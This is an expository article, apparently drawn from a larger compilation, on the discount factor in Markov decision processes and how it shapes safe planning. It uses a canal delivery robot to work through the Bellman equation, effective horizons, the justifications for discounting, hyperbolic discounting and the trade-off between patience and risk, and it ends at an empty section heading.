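# The discount factor in sequential decision problems and its effect on safe planning

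## Sequential decision problems and the discounted return

In a sequential decision problem, a decision maker acts repeatedly, and each action affects both the immediate reward and the situations that follow. Examples include stock control, medical treatment and robot navigation. To compare courses of action, planners need a single score for a whole stream of gains and losses, and the most common is the discounted return. This is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. When γ is near 0, only the next few steps matter much, while a γ close to 1 gives significant weight to rewards hundreds or thousands of steps away.

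The discount factor matters for safety because harm often comes long after the decision that caused it. A part may wear through, a patient may relapse, or a reservoir may run dry years later. A planner that gives late events almost no weight will accept such harm in exchange for a small early gain, even if its arithmetic is correct.

### A robot, a canal and a policy

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists delivery robots among the autonomous machines already in use. A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels in a town with a canal and picks one of two routes each round. The pavement is slow and safe, and the robot delivers one parcel per round. The towpath is quicker, so the robot delivers two, but each towpath round ends with a 2% chance that it slides into the water. Nobody recovers a sunk robot, so it makes no more deliveries.

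This example is a complete Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a sequential decision problem. It has two states, working and sunk. A working robot has two actions, pavement and towpath. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. After taking the pavement, the robot is certain to be working. After taking the towpath, it is working with probability 0.98 and sunk with probability 0.02. The reward is the number of parcels delivered that round.

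"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Whether this holds depends on how the designer describes the states. If every trip along the towpath also wore down the robot's brakes, "working" would no longer be a sufficient state, because two working robots with different brake wear would face different risks. The state would have to include the wear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone controller that observes user demand but not battery level, and so cannot make good charging decisions. When harm builds up slowly, the designer needs to include the damage in the states before choosing γ, because no discount factor helps a planner whose states leave it out.

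The designer also chooses the reward, which Bista calls "part of the model, not a fact of nature." Under the current reward, a robot that sinks loses only the reward for the parcels it would have delivered. The designer could add a penalty for sinking. Alternatively, the designer could leave harm out of the reward and limit it as a separate cost, which would make the model a constrained MDP.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. In a discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions, at least one optimal policy is deterministic and does not change over time. The robot therefore needs to compare only two policies, always taking the pavement and always taking the towpath.

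### Adding up the rewards

Write r₀ for the reward of the present step, r₁ for the next, and so on. The discounted return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose no reward is larger in size than r_max. Then G is at most r_max times the sum S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Everything after the first term of S is just γ times S again, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1−γ) for any γ below 1. Hence

|G| ≤ r_max/(1−γ).

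An endless stream of rewards has a finite discounted return, which is at most ten times the largest reward when γ = 0.9 and at most a hundred times when γ = 0.99.

The robot earns 1 on every round if it always takes the pavement, for a discounted return of 1/(1−γ). If it always takes the towpath, it is still working after t rounds with probability 0.98ᵗ, so its expected return is 2/(1−0.98γ).

| γ | Always pavement | Always towpath | Better policy |
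|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | towpath |
| 0.9 | 10 | 16.9 | towpath |
| 0.99 | 100 | 67.1 | pavement |
| 1 | infinite | 100 | pavement |

The canal is equally dangerous in every row. About half of all robots that keep to the towpath sink within 34 rounds, and they last 50 rounds on average. A planner with γ = 0.9 models this risk correctly and still takes it. The two scores cross at γ = 1/1.02, or about 0.98.

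With γ = 0, only the present reward counts, and the planner is myopic. As γ approaches 1, the first and the thousandth parcel come to weigh nearly the same. At γ = 1 there is no discounting, which is fine for a task that is sure to end, but on endless tasks the sum can diverge. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2022), a set of course notes, compares a policy that earns 1 at every step with another that earns 2. The second is better, but both totals are infinite, so we can't rank the policies by their totals. The usual solution is discounting, though policies can also be scored by average reward, the long-run reward per step.

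Another merit of the discounted return, as Hutter (2006) points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, is that a plan that maximises it today is still the best plan tomorrow. A planner that instead counts rewards only over a fixed number of steps ahead, and slides that window forward, can keep changing its plan.

### The value function and the Bellman equation

The value function gives the expected return from each state, either under a given policy or under the best one. Computing it looks like a job for someone with infinite patience, but the return has a convenient structure. It equals the present reward plus γ times the return that starts one step later. Applied to the best policy, this gives the Bellman equation:

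V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, p(s′|s,a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. For the robot, V(sunk) = 0, and

V(working) = max{ 1 + γV(working), 2 + 0.98γV(working) }.

The towpath earns one extra parcel but carries a 2% chance of losing everything the robot would have earned from the next round on, an expected loss of 0.02γV(working). With γ = 0.99, the value of a working robot is 100 and the expected loss is 1.98 parcels, so the pavement is better. With γ = 0.9, the value is 16.9 and the expected loss is only 0.31, so the towpath is better. Lowering γ favours the towpath because it reduces the value of the future earnings the robot could lose in the canal.

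V appears on both sides of the equation, so we have to solve for it. The simplest method is to guess V, put the guess into the right-hand side, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. At γ = 0.9, starting from zero, the guesses for a working robot are 2, 3.76, 5.32 and so on, approaching 16.9.

Discounting guarantees that this works. Let T be the update, V and W any two guesses, and d the largest difference between them in any state.

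1. In every state, V ≤ W + d.
2. A larger guess never produces a smaller result, so TV ≤ T(W + d).
3. Raising a guess by d in every state raises the result by exactly γd, because the probabilities sum to 1. So TV ≤ TW + γd.
4. The same argument with V and W exchanged gives TW ≤ TV + γd.

After the update, the gap is therefore at most γd. An update that shrinks every gap by at least a fixed proportion is called a contraction. Because the Bellman update is a contraction, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. At γ = 1 the gap need not shrink, so neither result is guaranteed. An economics course at MIT teaches the same proof and calls the properties used in steps 2 and 3 monotonicity and discounting.

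The guarantee also gets weaker as γ rises. After k updates the error is at most γᵏ times its initial value, so cutting it to a hundredth can take 44 updates at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999. Engineers therefore have a reason to prefer a low γ regardless of how much anyone cares about the future. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) notes that the size of γ helps to stabilise learning, and that researchers have come to treat it as another optimisation setting.

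### How far ahead γ reaches

Discounting has no sharp cut-off, so any "horizon" is a convention. The usual one is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps, which is also the sum of all the weights. Another is the half-life, the delay at which a reward keeps half its weight, found by solving γᵗ = ½ to get t = ln(½)/ln γ. The half-life is about ln 2, or 0.69, times as long as the usual effective horizon. Hutter tabulates both but reserves the term "effective horizon" for the half-life, so a quoted horizon could mean either.

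Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, apply the same arithmetic to the past, giving less weight to older allocations when a system has to share resources fairly. They show that the nearest m steps hold a share 1 − γᵐ of the total weight. When m = 1/(1−γ) and γ is near 1, γᵐ is close to 1/e, so about 63% of the weight lies within the effective horizon and about 37% lies beyond it. A stricter horizon can be defined as the number of steps that holds all but a chosen share ε of the weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives this number as ln ε/ln γ, rounded up to a whole step.

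| γ | Discount rate, −ln γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight within effective horizon | Steps holding 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 10 | 6.6 | 65% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 100 | 69 | 63% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 1,000 | 693 | 63% | 4,603 |

The discount rate, in the second column, is often confused with the discount factor γ. The rate is how fast the weight on future rewards decays, −ln γ per step, so γ = e^(−rate). A patient planner therefore has a high factor and a low rate. Some textbooks call γ the discount rate, so "a rate of 0.99" in one text and "a rate of 0.01" in another can describe the same planner. For γ near 1, the rate is almost exactly 1−γ, which makes the effective horizon roughly one divided by the rate.

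All of these are measured in steps. With a γ of 0.99, the effective horizon of 100 steps is 100 seconds if the planner decides every second, and 100 days if it decides once a day.

### Where the formula came from

Economists used discounting first. In 1937 Paul Samuelson weighted utility at date t by e^(−πt), with a constant rate π. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson's aim was to measure utility so that the size of a difference was meaningful as well as its sign, and that he used choices over time as a device for doing so. Tjalling Koopmans later provided the axioms that would justify the formula as a description of preferences. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, brought discounting to games that move from state to state. Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, credits Shapley with both the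 model and the proof that its competitive form has a discounted value. An MDP is such a game with only one player. Richard Bellman's work on dynamic programming, published in 1957, provided the recursive equation, and Ronald Howard's 1960 work provided a method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, set the value of one unit of income n days ahead at βⁿ. Blackwell considered the discounted problem solved by Howard, but found the case β = 1 "substantially more difficult" and treated it as the limit of discounted problems.

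### Beyond the horizon

*Dynamic Programming Lecture #15*, a set of notes from the University of California, Santa Barbara, shows that all rewards from step N onwards can together change the discounted return by at most r_max·γᴺ/(1−γ), where r_max is the largest reward available on a single step. With γ = 0.99 and N = 500, that is 0.66 r_max.

In a variant of the robot's problem, the towpath carries no risk of sinking, and the robot has only one chance to take it. Doing so earns one extra parcel but cracks an axle, which breaks exactly 500 rounds later and stops the robot from ever working again. At γ = 0.99, all the deliveries it would have made after the break are worth 0.66 of a parcel today. The extra parcel is worth 1, so the best policy is to take the towpath. A penalty for hurting a passer-by when the axle breaks would also be discounted, to less than a hundredth of its stated size.

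With γ = 0.999, the same lost deliveries are worth 606 parcels, and the robot stays on the pavement. But if the axle would last 7,000 rounds, the robot leaves the pavement even with this γ. Hutter makes the general point that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. Neither case involves a planning mistake. The planner's predictions include the crack and the date of the break, and it correctly maximises the score its designer chose. This leaves open what the person who sets γ should do about harm beyond the horizon.

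## Deciding what the discount factor stands for

Whether a planner should take into account an axle that will break in 500 rounds depends on why its designer set γ below 1. Designers usually do this for one of four reasons: the people they work for want rewards sooner, the rewards are money that can earn interest, the process might end before later rewards arrive, or discounting makes the mathematics easier. These reasons justify different values of γ and go wrong in different ways, but they all lead to the same formula, so the reason is easy to lose track of once γ is a number in a configuration file.

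### Impatience

An impatient planner wants good outcomes early. If a is better than b, it prefers a now and b next to b now and a next, with everything afterwards the same. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, did not assume this. Koopmans laid down simple conditions on preferences over endless streams of consumption and showed that they imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. The best known condition is stationarity. Write ax for the stream that starts with outcome a and then continues with stream x, one step late, and ≽ for "is at least as good as". Stationarity requires that

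ax ≽ ay if and only if x ≽ y.

When two plans share a first step, the planner can drop it and bring everything else forward by one step without changing its preference. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, pair this with another of Koopmans's conditions, initial-tradeoff independence:

abx ≽ cdx if and only if aby ≽ cdy.

A choice between two ways of spending today and tomorrow does not depend on what comes after tomorrow.

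Bleichrodt and colleagues repaired several technical faults in the original analysis. They assume that the planner's ranking of streams is complete and transitive and has some continuity, that the first step affects the ranking, and that two further conditions keep the totals finite. Under these assumptions, they proved that a planner satisfies stationarity and initial-tradeoff independence exactly when it ranks streams by Σ γᵗu(x_t), for some utility function u and a single γ between 0 and 1. The preferences determine that γ uniquely. A designer who uses γ to mean impatience is therefore not free to tune it, because the right value is set by the preferences of the person the planner serves.

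γ must be below 1 because, with γ = 1, a stream that is better by one unit at every step would be infinitely better, and the ranking would break down. Koopmans avoided this by assuming that a best and a worst stream exist. Bleichrodt and colleagues use a condition called tail robustness, under which a stream that is better than receiving b forever remains better when b replaces everything after some distant step. This condition is important for safety because it assumes that outcomes far enough in the future hardly matter. A designer who thinks that a catastrophe, however late, would outweigh any finite run of benefits rejects tail robustness, and no γ can represent that view.

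The argument also assumes an infinite future. For tasks of fixed length, *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2015) has to add impatience as a separate axiom. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) still derives exponential discounting, exactly γᵗ, when stationarity is allowed to fail by an amount that shrinks as delays lengthen. Koopmans dealt with streams known in advance. For uncertain streams, *Choquet expected utility across time without lotteries* (Bastianello and Faro, 2019) shows that a strong version of stationarity characterises discounted expected utility.

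### The objection to discounting welfare

These theorems describe an impatient planner but don't settle whether a planner should be impatient, especially when other people bear the consequences. The mathematician Frank Ramsey, writing about national saving in 1928, called it ethically indefensible to give later enjoyments less weight. Hardly anyone thinks an injury matters less because it happens farther away, and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it doesn't matter less because it happens later either. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death today outweighs 39 billion deaths 500 years from now.

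Parfit examined the reasons people give for discounting: later effects are less certain, later people may be richer, and we may owe more to those close to us. Some of these are good reasons, but none depends exactly on how far away an effect is in time. The robot's axle is certain to break in round 500, while tomorrow's weather is uncertain. A planner that discounts for delay as a stand-in for uncertainty therefore gives too little weight to the axle and too much to the weather. Parfit proposed counting each reason directly, which in an MDP means putting uncertainty into the transition probabilities and differences in wealth into the reward.

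Defenders of discounting can base a reply on Koopmans's work. *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a history of the theory on the HET Website, gives the example of a society that could improve life slightly and forever by starving its first generation. Without discounting, the endless small gains add up to more than any finite loss, so the planner starves that generation. Koopmans required the first period to count, which rules this out. An undiscounted problem may also have no best plan. A discussant in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* reports Koopmans's finding that, over an infinite horizon, some discount rates leave no utility function to maximise. If a forest yields more timber each year it stands, for example, an undiscounted planner always gains by waiting another year and so never cuts a tree.

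Both replies have force, but less than their defenders sometimes want. They depend on an endless future, and they support only some γ below 1. A γ of 0.999999 satisfies them as well as 0.99 does, and it barely discounts an injury 500 rounds away. Impatience seems a fair reason to discount the owner's own parcels if the owner prefers them early, but the passer-by whom the robot injures has not agreed to that preference.

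### Interest on money

When rewards are sums of money, the designer can calculate γ from an interest rate. At a rate of i per step, 1/(1+i) invested now becomes 1 at the next step, so γ = 1/(1+i). At 5% a year with one decision a day, γ is about 0.99987 and the effective horizon is roughly 20 years. The common choice of 0.99 per day would correspond to interest of about 3,800% a year, so a designer who chose it almost certainly didn't base it on an interest rate.

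A designer who adopts this reading must treat everything in the reward as something people can trade between dates at that rate. A repair bill of £10,000 due in ten years fits well, since £6,139 set aside today will pay it. An injury in ten years does not fit, because the same £6,139 could fund compensation, if somebody actually set it aside, but would not prevent the injury.

Market rates also compensate lenders for more than waiting. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* points out that a creditor should charge interest that reflects the chance that the debtor defaults. If the MDP already includes the chance of failure, a γ taken from the interest rate on a risky loan counts that chance twice.

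### A chance that the process ends

Discounting can also stand for the possibility that there will be no later steps. Suppose that after every step the process stops with probability 1−γ, whatever has happened so far, and that nothing after the stop counts. Let N be the last step that takes place. To reach step t, the process has to survive t chances of stopping, so P(N ≥ t) = γᵗ. The reward r_t enters the total only if N ≥ t. Because the stop is independent of the rewards,

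E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_N] = Σ P(N ≥ t) E[r_t] = Σ γᵗ E[r_t].

The right-hand side is the expected discounted return. The process lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is the effective horizon. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) use the equivalence to do without γ by replacing each termination probability T with 1 − γ(1 − T) and adding up undiscounted rewards.

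However, the two versions agree only on average. With γ = 0.99, a robot on the pavement has a discounted return of exactly 100. Under random stopping, its total also averages 100, but with a standard deviation of about 99. Roughly one robot in ten delivers ten parcels or fewer. A safety requirement about bad cases can therefore hold in one version and fail in the other.

A more dangerous mistake is to forget that a constant γ gives the same chance of stopping whatever the agent has done, so the agent cannot improve its chances of survival by choosing safer actions. Suppose a fleet manager learns that 2% of towpath rounds end in the canal, and therefore sets γ = 0.98 and leaves the canal out of the transition probabilities. The pavement now scores 1/0.02 = 50 and the towpath 2/0.02 = 100. The planner takes the towpath, because in its model robots disappear equally often on both routes.

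Restoring the canal to the transitions while keeping γ = 0.98 does not help much, because the towpath then scores 2/(1 − 0.98 × 0.98) = 50.5, still slightly ahead of the pavement's 50. The transitions now account for the towpath's risk, but γ still lowers the pavement's score for a risk that the pavement does not have. Reserving γ for hazards that the robot cannot influence, such as the company closing, fixes this. If those hazards total 0.1% per round, γ is 0.999, the pavement scores 1,000 and the towpath scores about 95.

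White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, provides a general form of this repair, in which the factor depends on the transition: γ(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to s′ by action a. Writing γ₁ for the factor on the first transition, γ₂ for that on the next, and so on, the return becomes

G = r₀ + γ₁r₁ + γ₁γ₂r₂ + γ₁γ₂γ₃r₃ + …

For the robot, the designer sets the factor to 0 on the transition into the water and to 0.999 on every other transition. This gives the same scores of 1,000 and 95. White's own purpose was to describe tasks that end and tasks that go on forever in one formalism. A factor of 0 ends an episode while the environment carries on, so the formalism needs no artificial final state.

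A discount factor of zero must be placed carefully, as White's taxi experiment shows. A simulated taxi receives a penalty of 1 for each step, except successful pick-ups and drop-offs, plus a small penalty for turning that doubles when a passenger is aboard. When White put a factor of 0.1 on the pick-up transition and 0.99 elsewhere, the taxi found the best route, with a total penalty of 7.7. With 0 on the pick-up, it ignored which way it would be facing afterwards, and the total was 8. White then applied the zero to the state of being at the pick-up point with the passenger aboard, rather than to the pick-up transition. The taxi collected the passenger, then repeatedly drove one square away, turned round and came back, indefinitely. Each return to that state cancelled all later penalties, so this loop had a smaller discounted penalty than making the delivery.

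A discount factor of zero removes everything that happens afterwards from the agent's return, including harm. An agent that expects mostly penalties will therefore seek out states where the factor is zero. Harm can also continue after the agent's rewards end, as when the sunken robot's battery leaks into the canal and keeps harming the town. The designer then has to subtract the whole later loss from the reward at the moment of sinking, because the robot receives no rewards afterwards.

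### Mathematical convenience

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error, adopted a fixed γ mostly for practical reasons. Pitis (2019) makes this point in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* and adds that nobody had established that fixed discounting suits general use. A fixed γ below 1 keeps total reward finite, makes the Bellman update a contraction, and makes learning more stable.

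A designer who discounts for these reasons is using 0.99 to approximate a different goal, one with a much higher γ or no discounting. This choice is defensible and can be tested, since the policy should stay the same as γ rises towards the intended value. The canal robot fails this test because its policy changes between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. Small changes in γ can matter too, and Pitis notes that raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by more than 10%.

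### What rationality requires

One might hope that the requirements of rational choice would single out a fixed γ and settle the matter. Pitis looked for such a result and found that they allow much more. The objects of preference in this work are prospects, each consisting of a starting state and the policy that the agent follows from there. Four of the seven axioms are the standard ones for expected utility. The other three concern time:

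- The agent ignores differences between policies that can never show up in its behaviour.
- It ranks its plans for the next step in the same way just before and just after acting (dynamic consistency).
- Changes to a plan that begin late enough make almost no difference (horizon continuity).

The main step of the proof is short. Fix a state s and an action a. Just before acting, the agent has a utility function over the plans it might follow next, and just after acting it has another. By dynamic consistency, both rank every plan and every lottery over plans alike. Two expected-utility functions that do this can differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier. Calling these R(s,a) and Γ(s,a) gives

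U(s, a, Π) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) E[U(s′, Π)],

where Π is the plan from the next step on. This has the form of the Bellman recursion, with a factor that varies by state and action. Nothing in the axioms makes Γ the same everywhere. It can even exceed 1 in places, as long as discounting wins in the long run.

Pitis gives an example of preferences that no fixed γ can represent. A walker follows one of three parallel cliff paths forever and can step down a level but never climb back. The utilities of staying on the paths are 100, 0 and 50. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that reproduce the value of the best plan give the path worth 100 a value of −30 and the path worth 0 a value of −20, reversing their order. A similar reversal occurs for every γ below 1, because a single reward per path has to represent both the worth of one more step there and the worth of staying forever, and a fixed γ fixes the relation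 between the two.

Still, for any such preferences and any γ below 1, there is a reward function that makes the right policy optimal. Pitis constructs it as R(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γE[U*(s′)], where U* is the utility of acting optimally. But this reward function can rank the other policies wrongly, which is a serious safety problem because an agent that has not found the best policy may choose the more harmful of two imperfect ones.

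Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reached a matching result from another direction. The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues identified exactly which preferences make it true. Besides the four expected-utility axioms they need one more, Temporal γ-Indifference. It requires that putting a transition t in front of two histories A and B scales the strength of preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1:

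u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a reward function r such that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every transition t and history h. The factor γ is the same for every transition only if the last axiom holds with a single number for all of them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that if preferences about the future ignore the past, each transition gets a reward and its own multiplier. They also show that a stronger axiom, additivity, forces every multiplier to equal 1, which means no discounting.

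Yet Koopmans's conditions do yield one fixed factor. Stationarity, which Pitis compares with dynamic consistency, is not enough to guarantee this. Suppose that V(ax) = u(a) + Γ(a)V(x), where the positive factor Γ(a) depends on the first outcome. Stationarity holds, because ax is better than ay exactly when x is better than y. But initial-tradeoff independence, which requires that the choice between two openings not depend on what follows them, fails. The streams abx and cdx give V(x) weights of Γ(a)Γ(b) and Γ(c)Γ(d), and if those weights differ, changing x can reverse a close choice between ab and cd.

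A fixed discount factor follows from assuming that near-term trade-offs don't depend on the later stakes. That assumption is reasonable for a list of payments on fixed dates, but wrong when the factor includes the agent's chance of surviving. The extra parcel from the towpath is worth a 2% risk of sinking if the robot has ten rounds left to work, but not if it has a thousand.

A designer who wants a firm limit on harm is already working outside this framework. Bowling and colleagues show that the preferences behind a constrained MDP can violate two of the expected-utility axioms, independence and continuity. For instance, adding even a tiny chance of a plan that breaks the limit may push an otherwise acceptable plan over the limit too. Continuity then fails, because no mixture of the two plans is exactly as good as a plan ranked between them.

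### When the hazard is unknown

If γ stands for a chance of ending, its designer needs to know that chance, and often does not. Let λ be the hazard rate, so that a reward due after time t survives with probability e^(−λt). Suppose the designer's uncertainty about λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, which has density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Averaging over it gives

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k)/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt).

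This is hyperbolic discounting. Peter Sozou derived it in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, where he stresses that the derivation involves no dislike of waiting. The planner only multiplies each reward by its probability of arriving.

A designer who is unsure of the hazard and uses its mean gives distant harm far too little weight. With a known hazard of 1% per step, a loss at step 500 has a weight of e⁻⁵, or 0.0067. With an unknown hazard that averages 1%, the weight is 1/(1 + 5) = 0.167, about 25 times as much. Processes that last long mostly have a low hazard, so low values dominate the average at long delays.

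However, the weights 1/(1 + kt) add up to infinity, so an endless constant reward again has no finite score, and the planner needs a finite horizon or a cap on the step-to-step factor.

### Plans that the planner will not keep

Hyperbolic discounting has a reputation for inconsistency. For example, suppose a planner with k = 1 must choose between a reward of 10 at step 5 and a reward of 15 at step 7. If it measures delay from the current step each time it decides, it prefers the larger reward at first but switches to the smaller one as step 5 approaches.

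| Judged at step | 10 at step 5 | 15 at step 7 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10/6 = 1.67 | 15/8 = 1.88 | 15 |
| 2 | 10/4 = 2.50 | 15/6 = 2.50 | neither |
| 5 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/3 = 5 | 10 |

A planner with a constant γ compares 10 with 15γ² on every date, so it never switches.

Suppose the reward of 10 is for delivering a heavy load at once, and the reward of 15 is for checking the brakes first and delivering the load two steps later. At step 0 the robot's plan includes the brake check, and an engineer reviews and approves the plan. From step 3 the robot prefers to skip the check, and at step 5 it does, although it has learned nothing new. The engineer assessed the plan correctly, but the robot was never going to carry it out.

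An unknown hazard causes this reversal only if the planner resets time to zero without updating its beliefs about the hazard. Surviving to step 5 is evidence that the hazard is low, and by Bayes' rule its mean falls from k to k/(1 + 5k), which is 1/6 here. The later reward is then worth 15/(1 + 2/6) = 11.25 at step 5, more than the earlier reward of 10, so a planner that updates keeps to its plan.

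According to HET Website's *Varying Time Preference*, Ramsey had already argued that a person who discounts future utility must do so at one constant rate or later abandon earlier plans. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this problem in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). A person who does not notice the conflict keeps making plans and dropping them, while one who notices it can bind their future self in advance or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. For an artificial planner, binding looks attractive if the original plan was safe, but less so if the plan contained an error, because the commitment would make the error harder to correct.

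*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the general condition for a planner that may use a different list of weights at each date. Its plans are consistent in every environment exactly when each date's list is a constant multiple of the original list over the remaining steps. Hyperbolic weights meet this condition if the planner keeps measuring delay from the original start date. If the weight w instead depends only on the delay from the present, consistency requires w(s + t) = w(s)w(t). The decreasing solutions of this equation are w(t) = γᵗ, so a planner that always measures delay from the present needs a constant discount factor γ to keep its plans consistent.

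*Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* reports that hyperbolic curves consistently fit people's choices between delayed rewards very well. A planner that infers its discounting from human choices could therefore learn people's preference reversals along with their preferences.

The 2019 paper *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, by Fedus and colleagues, was an early attempt to build hyperbolic discounting into deep reinforcement learning. It used the fact that the hyperbolic discount 1/(1 + kt) is a weighted average of γᵗ over all values of γ between 0 and 1. The agent learned value functions for several γ at once and added them up with suitable weights. But it applied the same weights at every step, so it always measured delay from the current step rather than from the start.

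Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, object that the resulting policy need not be optimal for any single objective. Their version gives the agent the time as part of its state and uses a factor that changes with it:

Q_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + (d_{t+1}/d_t) max over a′ of Q_{t+1}(s′,a′),

where Q_t is the value of an action at step t, d_t is the weight on step t as seen from the start, and the next state s′ is averaged over if it is random. With k = 1, the factor rises from 1/2 at step 0 to 10/11 at step 9. On 50 Atari video games, with three training runs each, the consistent agent beat the inconsistent one in 39, with a median improvement of 18%. It kept a considerable advantage over an inconsistent agent that also had access to the time, so the gain does not come just from knowing the clock. Game scores are not safety results, but they do show that the inconsistency has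 a cost in practice.

### Patience and caution

Moghimi and colleagues show that patience and aversion to risk are separate choices, so a high γ does not by itself make an agent cautious. In their example, an agent on a grid heads for one of six targets. The nearest, T₁, gives a reward of 40 or 0 with equal probability, and each later target takes two more moves to reach. T₂ gives 70 or 0, T₃ gives 40 or 10, T₄ always gives 20, T₅ gives 70 or 20, and T₆ gives 40 or 30. The agent scores a random return G by its entropic value, −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βG)], which penalises spread more heavily as β grows and approaches the average as β approaches 0.

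| Attitude to risk | Best target, exponential (γ = 0.8) | Best target, hyperbolic (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | T₂ | T₁ |
| Averse (β = 0.5) | T₃ | T₅ |
| More averse (β = 1.5) | T₄ | T₆ |

Each combination of discounting and risk attitude leads to a different target. Replacing exponential with hyperbolic discounting moves the neutral agent to an earlier target and both risk-averse agents to a later one. A designer therefore needs to know an agent's attitude to risk to predict which way a change of discounting will move its choice. Raising γ to make an agent cautious may instead produce one that is patient but willing to take risks.

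Discounting also weakens any risk aversion the designer builds in. For a gamble with mean μ and variance σ² whose payoff has weight d, the entropic value is approximately dμ − ½βd²σ², so the average outcome shrinks in proportion to d and the risk penalty in proportion to d². At γ = 0.99, a gamble that pays off 100 steps ahead keeps 37% of its average and 13% of its risk penalty. At 500 steps it keeps 0.66% and 0.004%. An agent that refuses a gamble over today's parcels can therefore accept the same gamble when the loss would fall far enough in the future. Moghimi and colleagues prove that, under an exponential tail, replacing the risk-averse agent with a risk-neutral one from step T onwards loses at most βΔ²D²/8 in value, where Δ is the range of the rewards and D is the total weight on the steps from T on.

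## Choosing between discounted, total and average reward

A designer who sets γ below 1 only because it makes the mathematics easier could use a score with no discount factor instead. Total reward adds up everything the agent earns, at full weight. Average reward, or gain, divides the total over the first T steps by T and lets T grow without limit:

g = lim (T→∞) (1/T) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}].

Total reward suits tasks that end. In a finite MDP, it is finite for every fixed policy (one that does not change over time) that is certain to reach a terminal state, after which all rewards are zero. On tasks that never end, the total can be infinite, which discounting prevents. Average reward exists for every fixed policy in a finite MDP, but *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) notes that the limit defining it need not exist in general. For example, if an agent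 earns 0 for one step, 1 for the next two, 0 for the next four and so on, its average reward so far keeps moving between about one third and two thirds.

For the canal robot, the pavement is better under both total and average reward. The pavement averages 1 parcel per round, while the towpath averages 0 because a robot that keeps to it eventually sinks and earns nothing more.

### A planner that never arrives

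When a task has a natural end, discounting can make the plan seriously worse. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six states in a row, numbered 0 to 5. A robot starts at 0 and must reach the goal at 5. Each step moves it one place up or down and costs x + 1 from state x, except that a step down from 0 leaves it at 0. At the goal, a termination action ends the task at no cost. Going straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at 0 for ever costs 1 per step, so the total is infinite, and a planner that minimises total cost goes to the goal.

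With discounting, the trip costs 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴ and staying costs 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, the trip costs 11.43 and staying costs 10, so the optimal policy is to stay forever. The two costs are equal when 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ = 5γ⁴, which gives γ ≈ 0.916. The robot stays where it is for every positive γ below that value.

The fault arises because discounting caps the total penalty for putting off the trip forever at 10, not because the goal is too far away. The goal is five steps away, within the effective horizon of ten steps at γ = 0.9. The fault is also easy to miss in testing. At this discount factor the robot also turns back from state 1, but it continues to the goal from state 2, so a tester who starts it there sees nothing wrong.

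Georgiev and colleagues prove that whenever the robot can reach the goal but can also go round in a loop, some choice of costs and γ makes looping forever optimal. They recommend using the true cost together with a termination action. They also consider average cost, in a version of the task that returns the robot to the start each time it reaches the goal and gives it a bonus B. In the example above, a round takes six steps including the reset, so its average cost is (15 − B)/6 per step. This is lower than the average cost of staying at 0 only if B exceeds 9. Too large a bonus favours short rounds and can make a quick but high-cost route optimal.

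### The case against discounting endless tasks

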